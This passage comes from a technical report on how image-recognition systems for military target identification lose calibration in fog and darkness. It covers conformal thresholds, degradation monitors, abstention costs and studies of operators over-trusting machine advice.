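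The results depend on the estimate of overall accuracy, and Penso compared three ways of obtaining it. The first makes 50 altered copies of the labelled images, for example by cropping or blurring them, and measures how accuracy falls as the copies become less like the originals. It then predicts accuracy on the new images from how much they differ from the originals. The second finds the cut-off at which the share of labelled images with lower model scores equals the model's error rate, then estimates the new error rate as the share of new images below that cut-off. The third retrains the network on its own predictions for the new images and measures how much its weights change. The table averages the Office-Home results over three adaptation methods.

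| Source of the accuracy estimate | Error in the estimate, points | Calibration error afterwards, % |
|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of labelled images | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Cut-off on the model's scores | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| Retraining on the model's own answers | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| True accuracy | 0 | 6.2 |

The cut-off is the easiest to use on a sensor platform, but it can underestimate error when the model is overconfident. In the two-class fog example, the model is wrong 2.3% of the time in clear air. A cut-off chosen to match that rate gives an estimated error of 12% in fog, while the true figure is 21%. After automatic gain pushes the scores back up, the estimate drops to 5%, but the true error is still 21%. Altered copies avoid this problem, but cropped and blurred images may not show how accuracy falls in fog.

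Scaling every band by the same ratio also assumes that accuracy changes by the same proportion in each. Penso found this roughly true for the image styles tested. In fog, however, distant vehicles might become unrecognisable while close ones remain clear, so accuracy could fall sharply in the low-scoring bands and hardly change in the top one. A single ratio would then lower the scores of close vehicles too much and those of distant vehicles too little.

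The method can also make calibration worse. When used with a different adaptation method on a shift from product images to ordinary photographs, it raised the calibration error from 15.9% to 18.6%. It also needs a batch of images from one condition, so a correction calculated in thick fog would no longer apply once the fog lifted. The tests used classifiers, so they did not measure missed objects.

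### A limit on missed objects

Conformal risk control chooses an operating threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a chosen limit. It does not turn scores into accurate probabilities. A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels, such as "tank or truck", that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

Taylor and colleagues apply the method to a detector they do not retrain. They run it on n labelled calibration images and calculate the average share of objects missed per image, R̂(τ), at each threshold τ. With a budget of α, they choose the highest threshold that satisfies

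$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the worst possible result on the next image, that the detector misses everything in it. Rearranging gives the largest share of misses allowed on the calibration images:

$$\hat{R}(\tau) \le \frac{(n+1)\alpha - 1}{n}$$

For a 20% budget and 99 images, the limit is 19/99, or 19.2%. With only 9 images it drops to 1/9, or 11.1%. With 4 images the detector may not miss anything, and with 3 no threshold can meet the budget. Suppose a detector gives these invented results on its calibration images:

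| Threshold | Average share of objects missed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 31% |
| 0.30 | 24% |
| 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.03 | 10% |

A small calibration set makes the system more cautious. The threshold would be 0.20 if these averages came from 99 images, but it would have to be 0.03 if they came from 9, which would let through many more false alarms.

The guarantee depends on the new image being as likely as any calibration image to be the hardest of the group. If the threshold were chosen from all n + 1 images, using the new image's true result, the average share of objects missed would stay within the budget. The new image's expected share would also stay within it, because any of the images could equally well have been the new one. The actual threshold is calculated using the worst possible result for the new image, so it is never higher than the hypothetical one and never leads to more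 missed objects.

The guarantee applies to the average miss rate across images, and an image with one object counts as much as an image with twenty. A detector can meet a 20% limit by finding every object in four images out of five and none in the fifth. It could also miss mostly distant vehicles, which may matter most to a military operator.

Taylor and colleagues tested YOLOv8x on real traffic scenes from DAWN, with an allowed miss rate of 20% and a separate threshold for each type of weather. In fog, rain, snow and sand, the detector missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in images held out from calibration, close to the limit the rule sets for about 100 calibration images. It produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With one threshold for all four weather types, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the allowed rate in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

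At night, keeping misses within the same 20% limit meant accepting far more false alarms, the 43 to 117 per image mentioned earlier for BDD100K. If a night image contained about 13 objects, as the daytime test images in the five-detector experiment did, the detector would find about 10 of them, and between one in five and one in twelve of its reports would be real. No threshold could have met a 10% limit, because the detector missed more than a tenth of the objects even at its lowest threshold.

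Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the user choose the price. The user sets λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Reporting a box that has probability p of being real costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and discarding it costs λp. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 10, the system reports any box with a probability of at least 9.1%. This cut-off is right only if the probabilities are accurate. In DAWN fog, the probabilities near it were only about half the true rate, so the system would have dropped objects it should have reported.

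The study is unfinished. The planned work includes a full comparison of the new rule with simpler ones, a separate recalibration for each type of weather, and a version with a guaranteed limit on misses.

Even a finished version would depend on test images that resemble the calibration set. A threshold set in light fog is not guaranteed to hold in dense fog, and consecutive frames from one foggy road are too alike to count as separate samples of fog in general. The theory allows for a difference between the two sets by loosening the bound, but how much to loosen it depends on the size of the difference, which is unknown in practice. Taylor and colleagues cite a variant that gives more weight to the calibration data thought to be closest to the current case. In simulated data with sudden changes, it reduced the average share missed from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%, but the weights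 were guesses about which data were most relevant.

Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to do this from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably detect fog.

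## Can a model tell that an image is too degraded to judge?

A software monitor trained to detect image damage can usually recognise heavy artificial damage. It is less reliable in real weather and can miss moderate darkening completely. A damaged image does not always lead to a wrong answer. The evidence comes mostly from everyday photographs and road scenes, with one experiment on hospital records and none on military sensors.

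An image can be hard to judge because the recogniser has no label for the object, such as a bulldozer, or because the image shows too little of a known type, such as a tank in thick fog. The first problem can occur even in a sharp picture taken on a clear day. Researchers call the arrival of a new class semantic shift, and a change in how known classes look covariate shift. A closer look or another sensor may reveal the tank, but a better image will not give the recogniser a label for the bulldozer.

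Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, could in principle catch both, but most OOD methods are designed to detect new classes. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that these methods may flag a clear picture of a new scene and miss a degraded picture of a familiar one.

### How the common scores work

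The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, the ordinary confidence score. If it falls below a threshold, the system treats the image as unfamiliar. Its weakness is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

The energy score keeps that level:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same confidence as logits of 1, −1 and −2, but the first set has an energy of −4.17 and the second has an energy of −1.17. Higher energy means less total support for the known classes, so the second set looks more suspicious.

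Other methods use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features f(x) lie from the average features μ_c of the nearest class, taking into account how much features normally vary:

$$d^2(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread of each feature and how features vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. If an image differs from the tank average by 2 units on only the first feature, it is one standard deviation away and d² = 1. If it differs by 2 units on only the second, it is four standard deviations away and d² = 16.

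The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from an image's features to those of the k-th closest training image. It does not assume that each class forms a single cluster around an average, but the system has to store features from the training set and search them for every new image.

Scores based on a model's own uncertainty can rate corrupted inputs as more reliable than clean ones. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one measurement in the test records by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. As the corruption grew, most of the models became worse at identifying the altered records, eventually doing much worse than guessing. This fits the theorem that ReLU networks become more confident as their inputs grow without limit.

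### How researchers grade them

The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar or degraded image is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Unlike the error-detection AUROC, it does not depend on whether the model labelled either image correctly.

Another common measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flags 95% of the degraded images, then report the share of clean images it also flags. Some papers use a similar name but set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the normal images, then report the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. The two numbers can differ a great deal for the same monitor, so a figure labelled "FPR@95" is hard to interpret without its definition.

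### Rejecting a whole image

A detector scores each box, but an operator may need to know whether to trust the image at all. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, built detectors that can reject an image. They define a detection's uncertainty as 1 − p, where p is its score, and average the three lowest uncertainties in an image to get the uncertainty of the whole image.

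Averaging uncertainty over only the most confident detections avoids the noise from low-scoring boxes. Suppose a detector returns three boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and another 97 with scores of 0.05. If uncertainty is one minus the score, the average over all 100 boxes is 0.93, which would suggest that the image is too degraded to judge, but the average over the top three is 0.20.

To create images that the detector should reject, Oksuz and colleagues blacked out every labelled object in copies of their validation images. They then chose the rejection threshold that best separated the originals from the blacked-out copies. This worked better than setting the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. For Faster R-CNN, it raised balanced accuracy from 83.2% to 87.7%. Balanced accuracy is high only if the detector accepts most ordinary images and rejects most unsuitable ones.

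They tested detectors for everyday photographs and for driving. Each test used 45,000 ordinary images, copies of those images with three levels of damage, and 110,000 images containing none of the objects the detector was trained to find. The AUROC for separating the ordinary images from those without such objects was 94% to 98%, but it varied with how different the two sets were. For the everyday detectors, it was above 99% on close-ups of house numbers but only 84% to 86% on photographs from the same source as the ordinary test images.

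These figures do not show how well the method recognises fog, because the test penalised a detector for rejecting mildly or moderately damaged images, which it was expected to handle. At the highest strength of damage, the detector could choose whether to reject the image. Encouragingly, uncertainty rose with damage, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. But when Becker and colleagues later used the same kind of score to separate clean photographs from damaged ones, the best version had an AUROC of 78% for the strongest damage and about 53%, close to chance, for the mildest.

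The method also gives high uncertainty to any image with no confident detections, whether fog has hidden the vehicles or the camera is pointing at an empty field on a clear day. This is a problem for target recognition because surveillance cameras often record empty fields. Conversely, three nearby trucks with high scores could make the system accept an image in which fog has hidden everything beyond them.

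### A monitor trained on damage

Becker and colleagues, mostly at Fraunhofer IOSB in Germany, tried to measure image damage without relying on detections. They attached a small network to several layers of an existing detector. The network turns each image into a vector of length 1, and training arranges these vectors by type of damage instead of by subject.

For each training step, they draw a random sequence of damaging operations, such as blur followed by noise and compression. They apply the same sequence to two different photographs, and training pulls the two vectors together while pushing all the others in the batch away. In simplified form, the loss for one pair is

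$$\ell = -\log\frac{\exp(z_A\cdot z_B/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_A\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here z_A and z_B are the vectors of the matching pair, and the sum runs over every image in the batch except A. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest vectors. Because the two photographs show different things, the network can lower the loss only by responding to the damage.

Some of the images pushed away are deliberately hard to distinguish. The researchers make them by cropping the middle of a damaged photograph and enlarging it to full size, which keeps much of the subject but loses resolution. Without this step, the AUROC for the strongest damage fell from 97.1% to 91.5%.

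The monitor then needs a reference point for a good image. Becker and colleagues average the vectors of clean training photographs to get a prototype μ, also scaled to length 1, and score a new image by its distance from it:

$$S(x) = 1 - z(x)\cdot\mu$$

A vector 20 degrees from the prototype scores 0.06, and one 60 degrees away scores 0.5. The system flags an image if its score, S, exceeds a threshold chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms on clean images. Changing the camera may require a new threshold.

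They trained the monitor on COCO photographs and tested it on other COCO photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, some of which were not used in training. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating clean images from damaged ones at three of the five strengths of damage.

| Monitor | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
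| Mahalanobis distance | 62.9 | 70.3 | 74.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.9 | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| BRISQUE (image-quality measure) | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Classifier trained on clean and damaged images | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Degradation manifold | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |

Much of the new method's advantage comes simply from training on damaged images. A plain classifier that used the same features and the same kinds of damage, but was trained only to label images "clean" or "damaged", came within about three points of the new method on mild damage.

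A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms. When set to detect 95% of degraded images, the monitor also flagged 57% of clean images when the damage was mildest and 9% when it was strongest. If 500 of 10,000 images were degraded, catching 475 of them would produce about 5,400 false alarms for mild damage and 840 for strong damage. Only 8% of the flags would be correct for mild damage and 36% for strong damage. An operator would probably start to ignore such a monitor in good weather.

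The monitor adds little computing time, about 0.67 milliseconds per image on the researchers' graphics processor. Training the detector and the monitor as one network did not save enough computation to justify the resulting loss of detection accuracy. A good detector learns to ignore the image damage that a monitor has to respond to.

### Real weather and darkness

Becker and colleagues also tested the monitor on three collections of real road scenes, with and without artificial weather in its training. These are the AUROC figures for separating clear scenes from bad weather, again in per cent:

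| Collection and condition | No weather in training | Artificial weather in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog, dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog, heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K, heavy rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL, dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
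| DSERT-RoLL, light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| DSERT-RoLL, light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

Training with artificial weather helped in every case, most of all in light snow, where the monitor had been performing at about chance level. Real fog was harder to recognise than artificial fog, on which the AUROC was about 99% even without weather in training. Scores on two collections of dense fog were 81.5% and 97.3%, so results from one test site are a poor guide to results at another. The figures for heavy weather are probably too high, because the researchers chose scenes with obvious effects and removed doubtful ones from two of the collections.

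Darkness may be a more serious gap. On artificially darkened photographs, the monitor's AUROC stayed between 49% and 51% at the first four strengths, then jumped to 98% at the fifth, so it could not distinguish a moderately dark picture from a normal one. This matters if the detector also fails in moderate darkness, and road detectors lost more accuracy at night than in any other condition. Becker and colleagues' tests on real scenes covered rain, snow and fog but not night.

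### Image-quality measures and visibility sensors

BRISQUE, a 2012 method, uses the statistics of an image's pixels to estimate how good the image would look to a person. It beat both the Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour method at every level of degradation, without access to the detector. It is a reasonable first check for an engineer who cannot retrain a recogniser or inspect its internals.

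Cruder measures did badly. Entropy, here the variety of grey levels in an image, had an AUROC of 55% to 60%, and a measure of fine detail had 57% to 68%. Both probably fail to distinguish damage from the scene itself, since a sharp picture of a snowfield also has few grey levels and little detail. Most newer quality measures based on neural networks did no better than BRISQUE. The exception was ARNIQA, which beat BRISQUE at most levels of damage when the researchers compared its internal description of an image with clean photographs.

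A visibility sensor avoids the problem of scene content because it measures the air. In uniform fog by daylight, the contrast of an object at distance R falls roughly as

$$C(R) = C_0\,e^{-3R/V}$$

where C_0 is its contrast up close and V is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 1 km, a truck at 200 m keeps 55% of its contrast, one at 500 m keeps 22%, and one at 1 km keeps 5%. With a range to each object, a system could accept the near truck and doubt the far one. An image-level flag has to treat them alike.

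The instrument usually samples the air beside the sensor, so it may miss a fog bank halfway to the target. It also does not detect a dirty lens, motion blur or a vehicle at the same temperature as the ground, and the formula needs different values for thermal cameras. Becker and colleagues did not compare their monitor with a weather or visibility sensor, so it is unclear which gives better warning. Using both seems sensible, especially since Taylor and colleagues could not reliably detect fog from the camera image alone.

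### Unusual is not the same as wrong

Suppose a recogniser classifies 700 of 1,000 foggy images correctly. A monitor that detects fog perfectly, with an AUROC of 1 for separating fog from clear weather, could flag all 1,000. It would stop all 300 errors but also reject the 700 correct classifications.

| Policy | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every image | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
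| Reject every image | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Reject half at random | 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| Keep the 500 with the best scores | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The policy in the last row needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones among the foggy images. Its error-detection AUROC is 0.74, computed only from whether the system kept or rejected each image. It still rejects 250 right answers, half of its rejections.

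Becker and colleagues accept that their score does not predict whether a particular answer is wrong. But across 24 kinds of damage at five strengths each, the damage that the monitor recognised most easily tended to reduce detection accuracy most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, partly because the AUROC cannot rise above 100% while accuracy keeps falling. This supports using the monitor as a general warning, but it does not show which individual foggy images to reject.

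Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a classifier trained only on known classes often lacks the information needed to recognise an unknown one. Feature distances measure whether an image's features are unusual, and softmax scores measure whether the network is uncertain which known label to choose. An image from outside the training distribution may have ordinary features and receive a confident label.

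One of their networks learned to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs, a class the network had not been trained on, with an AUROC of only 0.54, because separating the three training classes did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. A tank recogniser could fail in the same way on a self-propelled gun that is not among its classes. Results were similarly uneven in the radar tests with unlisted vehicles.

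Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images. For example, a network is rightly unsure which label to give a photograph that contains several known objects. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate such photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

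They reject several proposed fixes. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, so it would vanish with unlimited data from the known classes, even though unknown classes would still exist. Modelling how common each kind of image is has a different flaw, because even a perfect model of normal inputs can miss the best rule for detecting unfamiliar ones. In an example where each input is a single number, normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

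Training a network to be unsure about a set of outlier images is more directly relevant to bad weather. In tests by Li and colleagues, it helped detect most new classes but reduced accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. They would often prefer a model that stays accurate on noisy images to one that flags them. That makes sense as long as the image still contains enough information to identify the target. If fog hides the target, even a robust model can't recognize it, and the system can at best warn the user.

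Their case is strongest against using a classifier to recognise new classes, which is what most of their experiments tested. Their objection that an ordinary classifier lacks the necessary information does not apply to a monitor trained on damaged images. Becker and colleagues keep this monitor separate so that the detector can stay robust. However, the monitor still faces the problem that a damaged image does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

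*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traces some bad results to a faulty test. One widely used test had included a class from the model's training data among the supposedly unfamiliar images, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper treats its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues, and it also finds a gap between ordinary methods and those with access to the unfamiliar data.

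Research on failure prediction focuses on a model's wrong answers. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that many out-of-distribution (OOD) scores can also predict misclassifications, but that researchers usually evaluate the two uses separately. It argues for testing a system on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, which would count both kinds of error. This is closer to an operator's situation, because a wrong "tank" report does the same harm whether the object was a vehicle outside the model's classes or a truck in fog.

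### What should follow a flag?

The system can abstain from judging an image. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024), a guide for engineers, represents abstention as an "I don't know" output and recommends choosing the form of self-assessment by how it affects later decisions. Abstention is useful only if a person or another system can then make the decision.

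A less drastic response is to report a broader class. If a recogniser gives 0.50 to "tank", 0.25 to "armoured personnel carrier", 0.20 to "truck" and 0.05 to "no vehicle", it can report "vehicle" at 0.95 instead of "tank" at 0.50. The scores can be added because the classes do not overlap, but the sum is only as reliable as the scores in it. If fog has made the model overconfident that a vehicle is present, the broader label will not help. The label may also be too vague to act on, though it could be enough to point another sensor in the right direction.

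Switching sensors, for example from a camera to radar in fog, helps if the new sensor fails for different reasons. Becker and colleagues also suggest switching to another model or processing the image before trying again. Processing can create false confidence, as automatic gain did in the earlier fog example, so the system should keep the flag from the original image.

Looking again works best if something changes between looks. In fog with a visibility of 1 km, moving from 1 km to 500 m away raises the remaining contrast from 5% to 22%. Averaging four frames from the same position would halve random sensor noise but would not reduce the effect of the fog. Both options take time, and a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h moves about 140 m in ten seconds. A closer approach may also expose the aircraft or crew.

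### The cost of abstaining

Let an error cost E and an abstention cost A. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, so the system should give it when

$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{E}$$

If the penalty for an abstention (A) is a fifth of the penalty for an error (E), the cut-off is 0.8. In the example of 1,000 foggy images, the total penalty is 300E for accepting everything, 1,000A for rejecting everything, and 50E + 500A for keeping the best 500. Keeping 500 has the lowest total of the three if A is between a tenth and a half of E. If A is more than half of E, the system should answer every time, even though it will be wrong on 300 images.

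Canal and colleagues describe a game in which a player can keep $20 or give it up to open a box that may contain $100. An AI system estimates the chance that the money is there. They put the break-even chance at 25%, but it should be 20%, since the player gives up $20 for a chance at $100. This does not affect their main conclusion that the estimate has to be accurate near the break-even point, while an error between 70% and 90% would not change the decision. In fog, a cut-off chosen on clean images may no longer correspond to the same probability, which is how wrong answers got past a fixed threshold in the glare experiment. Conformal thresholds also depend on the conditions in which engineers set them.

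Treating every error as equally serious also hides the worst case, in which the object really is a threat. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 foggy images show a tank, and the recogniser is as accurate on them as on the rest. If the system accepts every image, it reports 70 tanks and mislabels 30. If it keeps only the best 500 images, it reports 45 tanks, mislabels 5 and withholds 50. Errors across all 1,000 images fall from 300 to 50, but unreported tanks rise from 30 to 55 unless someone examines the withheld images.

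The recogniser would have labelled 25 of the 50 withheld tanks correctly, so a person or second sensor must recognise more than 25 of them for the system to find more tanks with abstention than without it. If tanks are usually farther away than other vehicles, the system will withhold a larger share of them, and the number found will depend even more on this follow-up.

An abstention must also look different from an empty scene. If the system removes doubtful detections from the display, an operator may mistake a fogged-in road for an empty one. Marking the area "not assessed" reminds the operator that a threat could be there, and a tentative "possible vehicle" label could help the operator decide which part of the image to check first. However, a system that abstains on most images offers little help when fog lasts all day, and an opponent who knows this could produce the same effect with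 smoke.

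## Why is a confident error worse when the operator sees poorly too?

In aided recognition, the operator is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. This works only if the operator has another way to identify the target, and often the only other way is to look at the same scene. Fog or darkness then causes the machine to make more mistakes and makes it harder for the operator to notice them. If the confidence score also stays high, nothing on the display shows that the operator's check has stopped working.

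The evidence for this argument is piecemeal. An example with invented numbers illustrates how a model's confident error and an operator's poor view combine. Experiments with soldiers, cadets, students and the public show how people respond to a machine's advice, but none used real fog or a working recognition system. Official reviews of friendly-fire incidents add evidence from combat.

### How the errors combine

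Suppose a recogniser and its operator perform like this:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the machine gets wrong | 5% | 30% |
| Machine errors the operator catches | 80% | 20% |
| Targets still wrong after the check | 1% | 24% |
| Average displayed score | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The machine makes six times as many errors in fog, and the operator misses four times as large a share of them, so 24 times as many wrong identifications get through. The score falls by only 0.03, a mismatch like the one in the earlier example of fog with automatic gain.

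The 20% in the table is the operator's success rate on the targets that the machine got wrong, which may be much lower than the operator's success rate on all targets. Suppose 500 vehicles are near and 500 are far away in fog. The machine mislabels 25 of the near ones and 275 of the far ones. The operator can identify 80% of the near vehicles and 15% of the far ones, or 47.5% overall. A planner who applied that overall figure to the machine's 300 errors would expect the operator to miss about 158 of them. The operator would actually miss about 239, because most of the errors are on far vehicles, which the operator rarely identifies either.

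Operators can also overrule the machine when it is right. If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the operator wrongly changes, the final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)\,r$$

If the operator in fog changes 10% of the right answers, the final error rate is 24% + 7%, or 31%. That is slightly worse than the machine's 30% error rate with no check.

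### How a high score misleads a careful operator

An operator can be misled without being lazy or gullible. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common, and the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. The machine reports "tank, 0.92", but the operator looks through the fog and is 80% sure that the vehicle is a truck. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying their odds:

$$\frac{0.92}{0.08} \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} \approx 2.9$$

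The odds are 2.9 to 1 in favour of a tank, a probability of 74%, so the operator should accept the report. But the machine is right only 70% of the time in fog. If its score matched that accuracy, at 0.70, the odds would be 0.58 to 1, a probability of 37%, and the operator should overrule it.

Under these assumptions, the operator should overrule the machine whenever their own certainty is higher than its score. An inflated score raises the certainty needed to overrule it, just when poor visibility makes the operator least likely to be certain. A low score would also give the operator a reason to wait, move closer or ask for another sensor.

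The assumption that the model and the operator make errors independently is optimistic. If fog hides a gun barrel from both the camera and the operator, the model and the operator may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgments would be.

### Soldiers judging distant figures

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, studied how soldiers use a machine's threat estimate in virtual reality. They tested 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29, excluding the others for reasons including discomfort, very poor performance and drowsiness judged from eye tracking.

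In each trial, a figure in uniform walked towards the participant along a street, starting from 50 or 75 metres away. The participant had to decide from the camouflage whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some uniforms had a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others blended the two.

A box marked the figure in all three conditions. In two of them, a bar or a row of dots above the box showed a simulated machine estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

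The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, but found little evidence that the display affected the overall error rate. Distance did affect it. Participants were wrong about 40% of the time when the figure started far away and 30% when it started near. The display seemed to matter for one kind of decision, as these estimated error rates for pure camouflage patterns show:

| Starting distance | Participant's answer | Box only | Box and bar | Box and dots |
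|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | "Enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 m | "Friendly" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| 75 m | "Enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| 75 m | "Friendly" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

When the display showed only a box, the soldiers were more careful about saying "enemy" than "friendly", which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training against friendly fire. When it showed a machine estimate, that caution disappeared for distant figures. Of every 100 distant figures the soldiers called enemies, 33 to 39 were friendly, up from 18 with only the box. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the machine more when they found the target hard to see.

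That explanation fits the joint-error argument, but the evidence for it is weak. The 95% intervals overlap widely, at 6% to 34% for the 18% figure and 20% to 47% for the 33% figure. The published interval for the 39% figure is 1% to 22%, which doesn't contain 39%. It is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the interval for "enemy" answers at 50 m with a box only. The paper's table also compares "enemy" with "friendly" answers within each display rather than comparing the displays directly.

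This experiment used distance as a substitute for poor visibility. A figure 75 metres away is smaller but keeps its contrast, and it becomes easier to see as it approaches, while a figure in fog may stay indistinct for much longer. The machine's estimate was also least accurate when the figure was far away. One cannot tell how much of the trust in that estimate was misplaced without knowing how accurate it was.

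### Reversing a decision to kill on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people followed advice designed to be worthless. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Each photograph was marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

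A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participant's answer at random. The participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants never learned whether their answers or the robot's were right. The first experiment used students in a laboratory, and the second used an online sample.

| | Students (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
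|---|---|---|
| Right before any advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Initial confidence of those who kept their answer | 66% | 67% |
| Initial confidence of those who changed it | 49% | 50% |

The students were usually right at first and there were only two possible answers, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. The students still changed their answers in more than half of the disagreements. They also reversed their decisions about whether to fire in 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

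Participants who were less sure of what they had seen deferred to the robot more often, as one would expect of an operator in fog. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement was random and therefore uninformative. In bad weather, an operator who half-recognises a tank and then sees "tank, 0.92" could become much surer without any new reliable evidence.

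The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements when a plain machine gave advice as text, and in 67.9% when the advice came from a humanoid that talked and gestured. A recognition system with an ordinary screen would therefore probably have the same problem.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military targeting. It tested memory of a briefly shown symbol, which participants could not look at again, and the participants had no relevant training. The reversal rates therefore should not be read as estimates for drone crews.

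### Who is most likely to give way?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested who is prone to it by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-recognition task. Participants identified each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst.

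People with middling knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the algorithm. Their estimated chance of doing so was about 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so over 25% of the time.

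Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from the algorithm. These rounds hid more of the aircraft, so they most closely resemble poor visibility. But they also allowed less time and always came last, so the hidden features may not explain the whole increase. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

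In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample. They counted only the easier trials, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of all these trials, and the public in 9.0%. In just the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

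This suggests that military training may help, although the cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The comparison is little evidence about fog, because it left out the rounds in which a participant could not verify the answer.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the supposedly tested adviser was no more accurate. A high confidence score in fog could mislead a well-trained operator in the same way.

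A recogniser's good record in clear weather may make things worse by leaving the operator poorly prepared for its errors in fog. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

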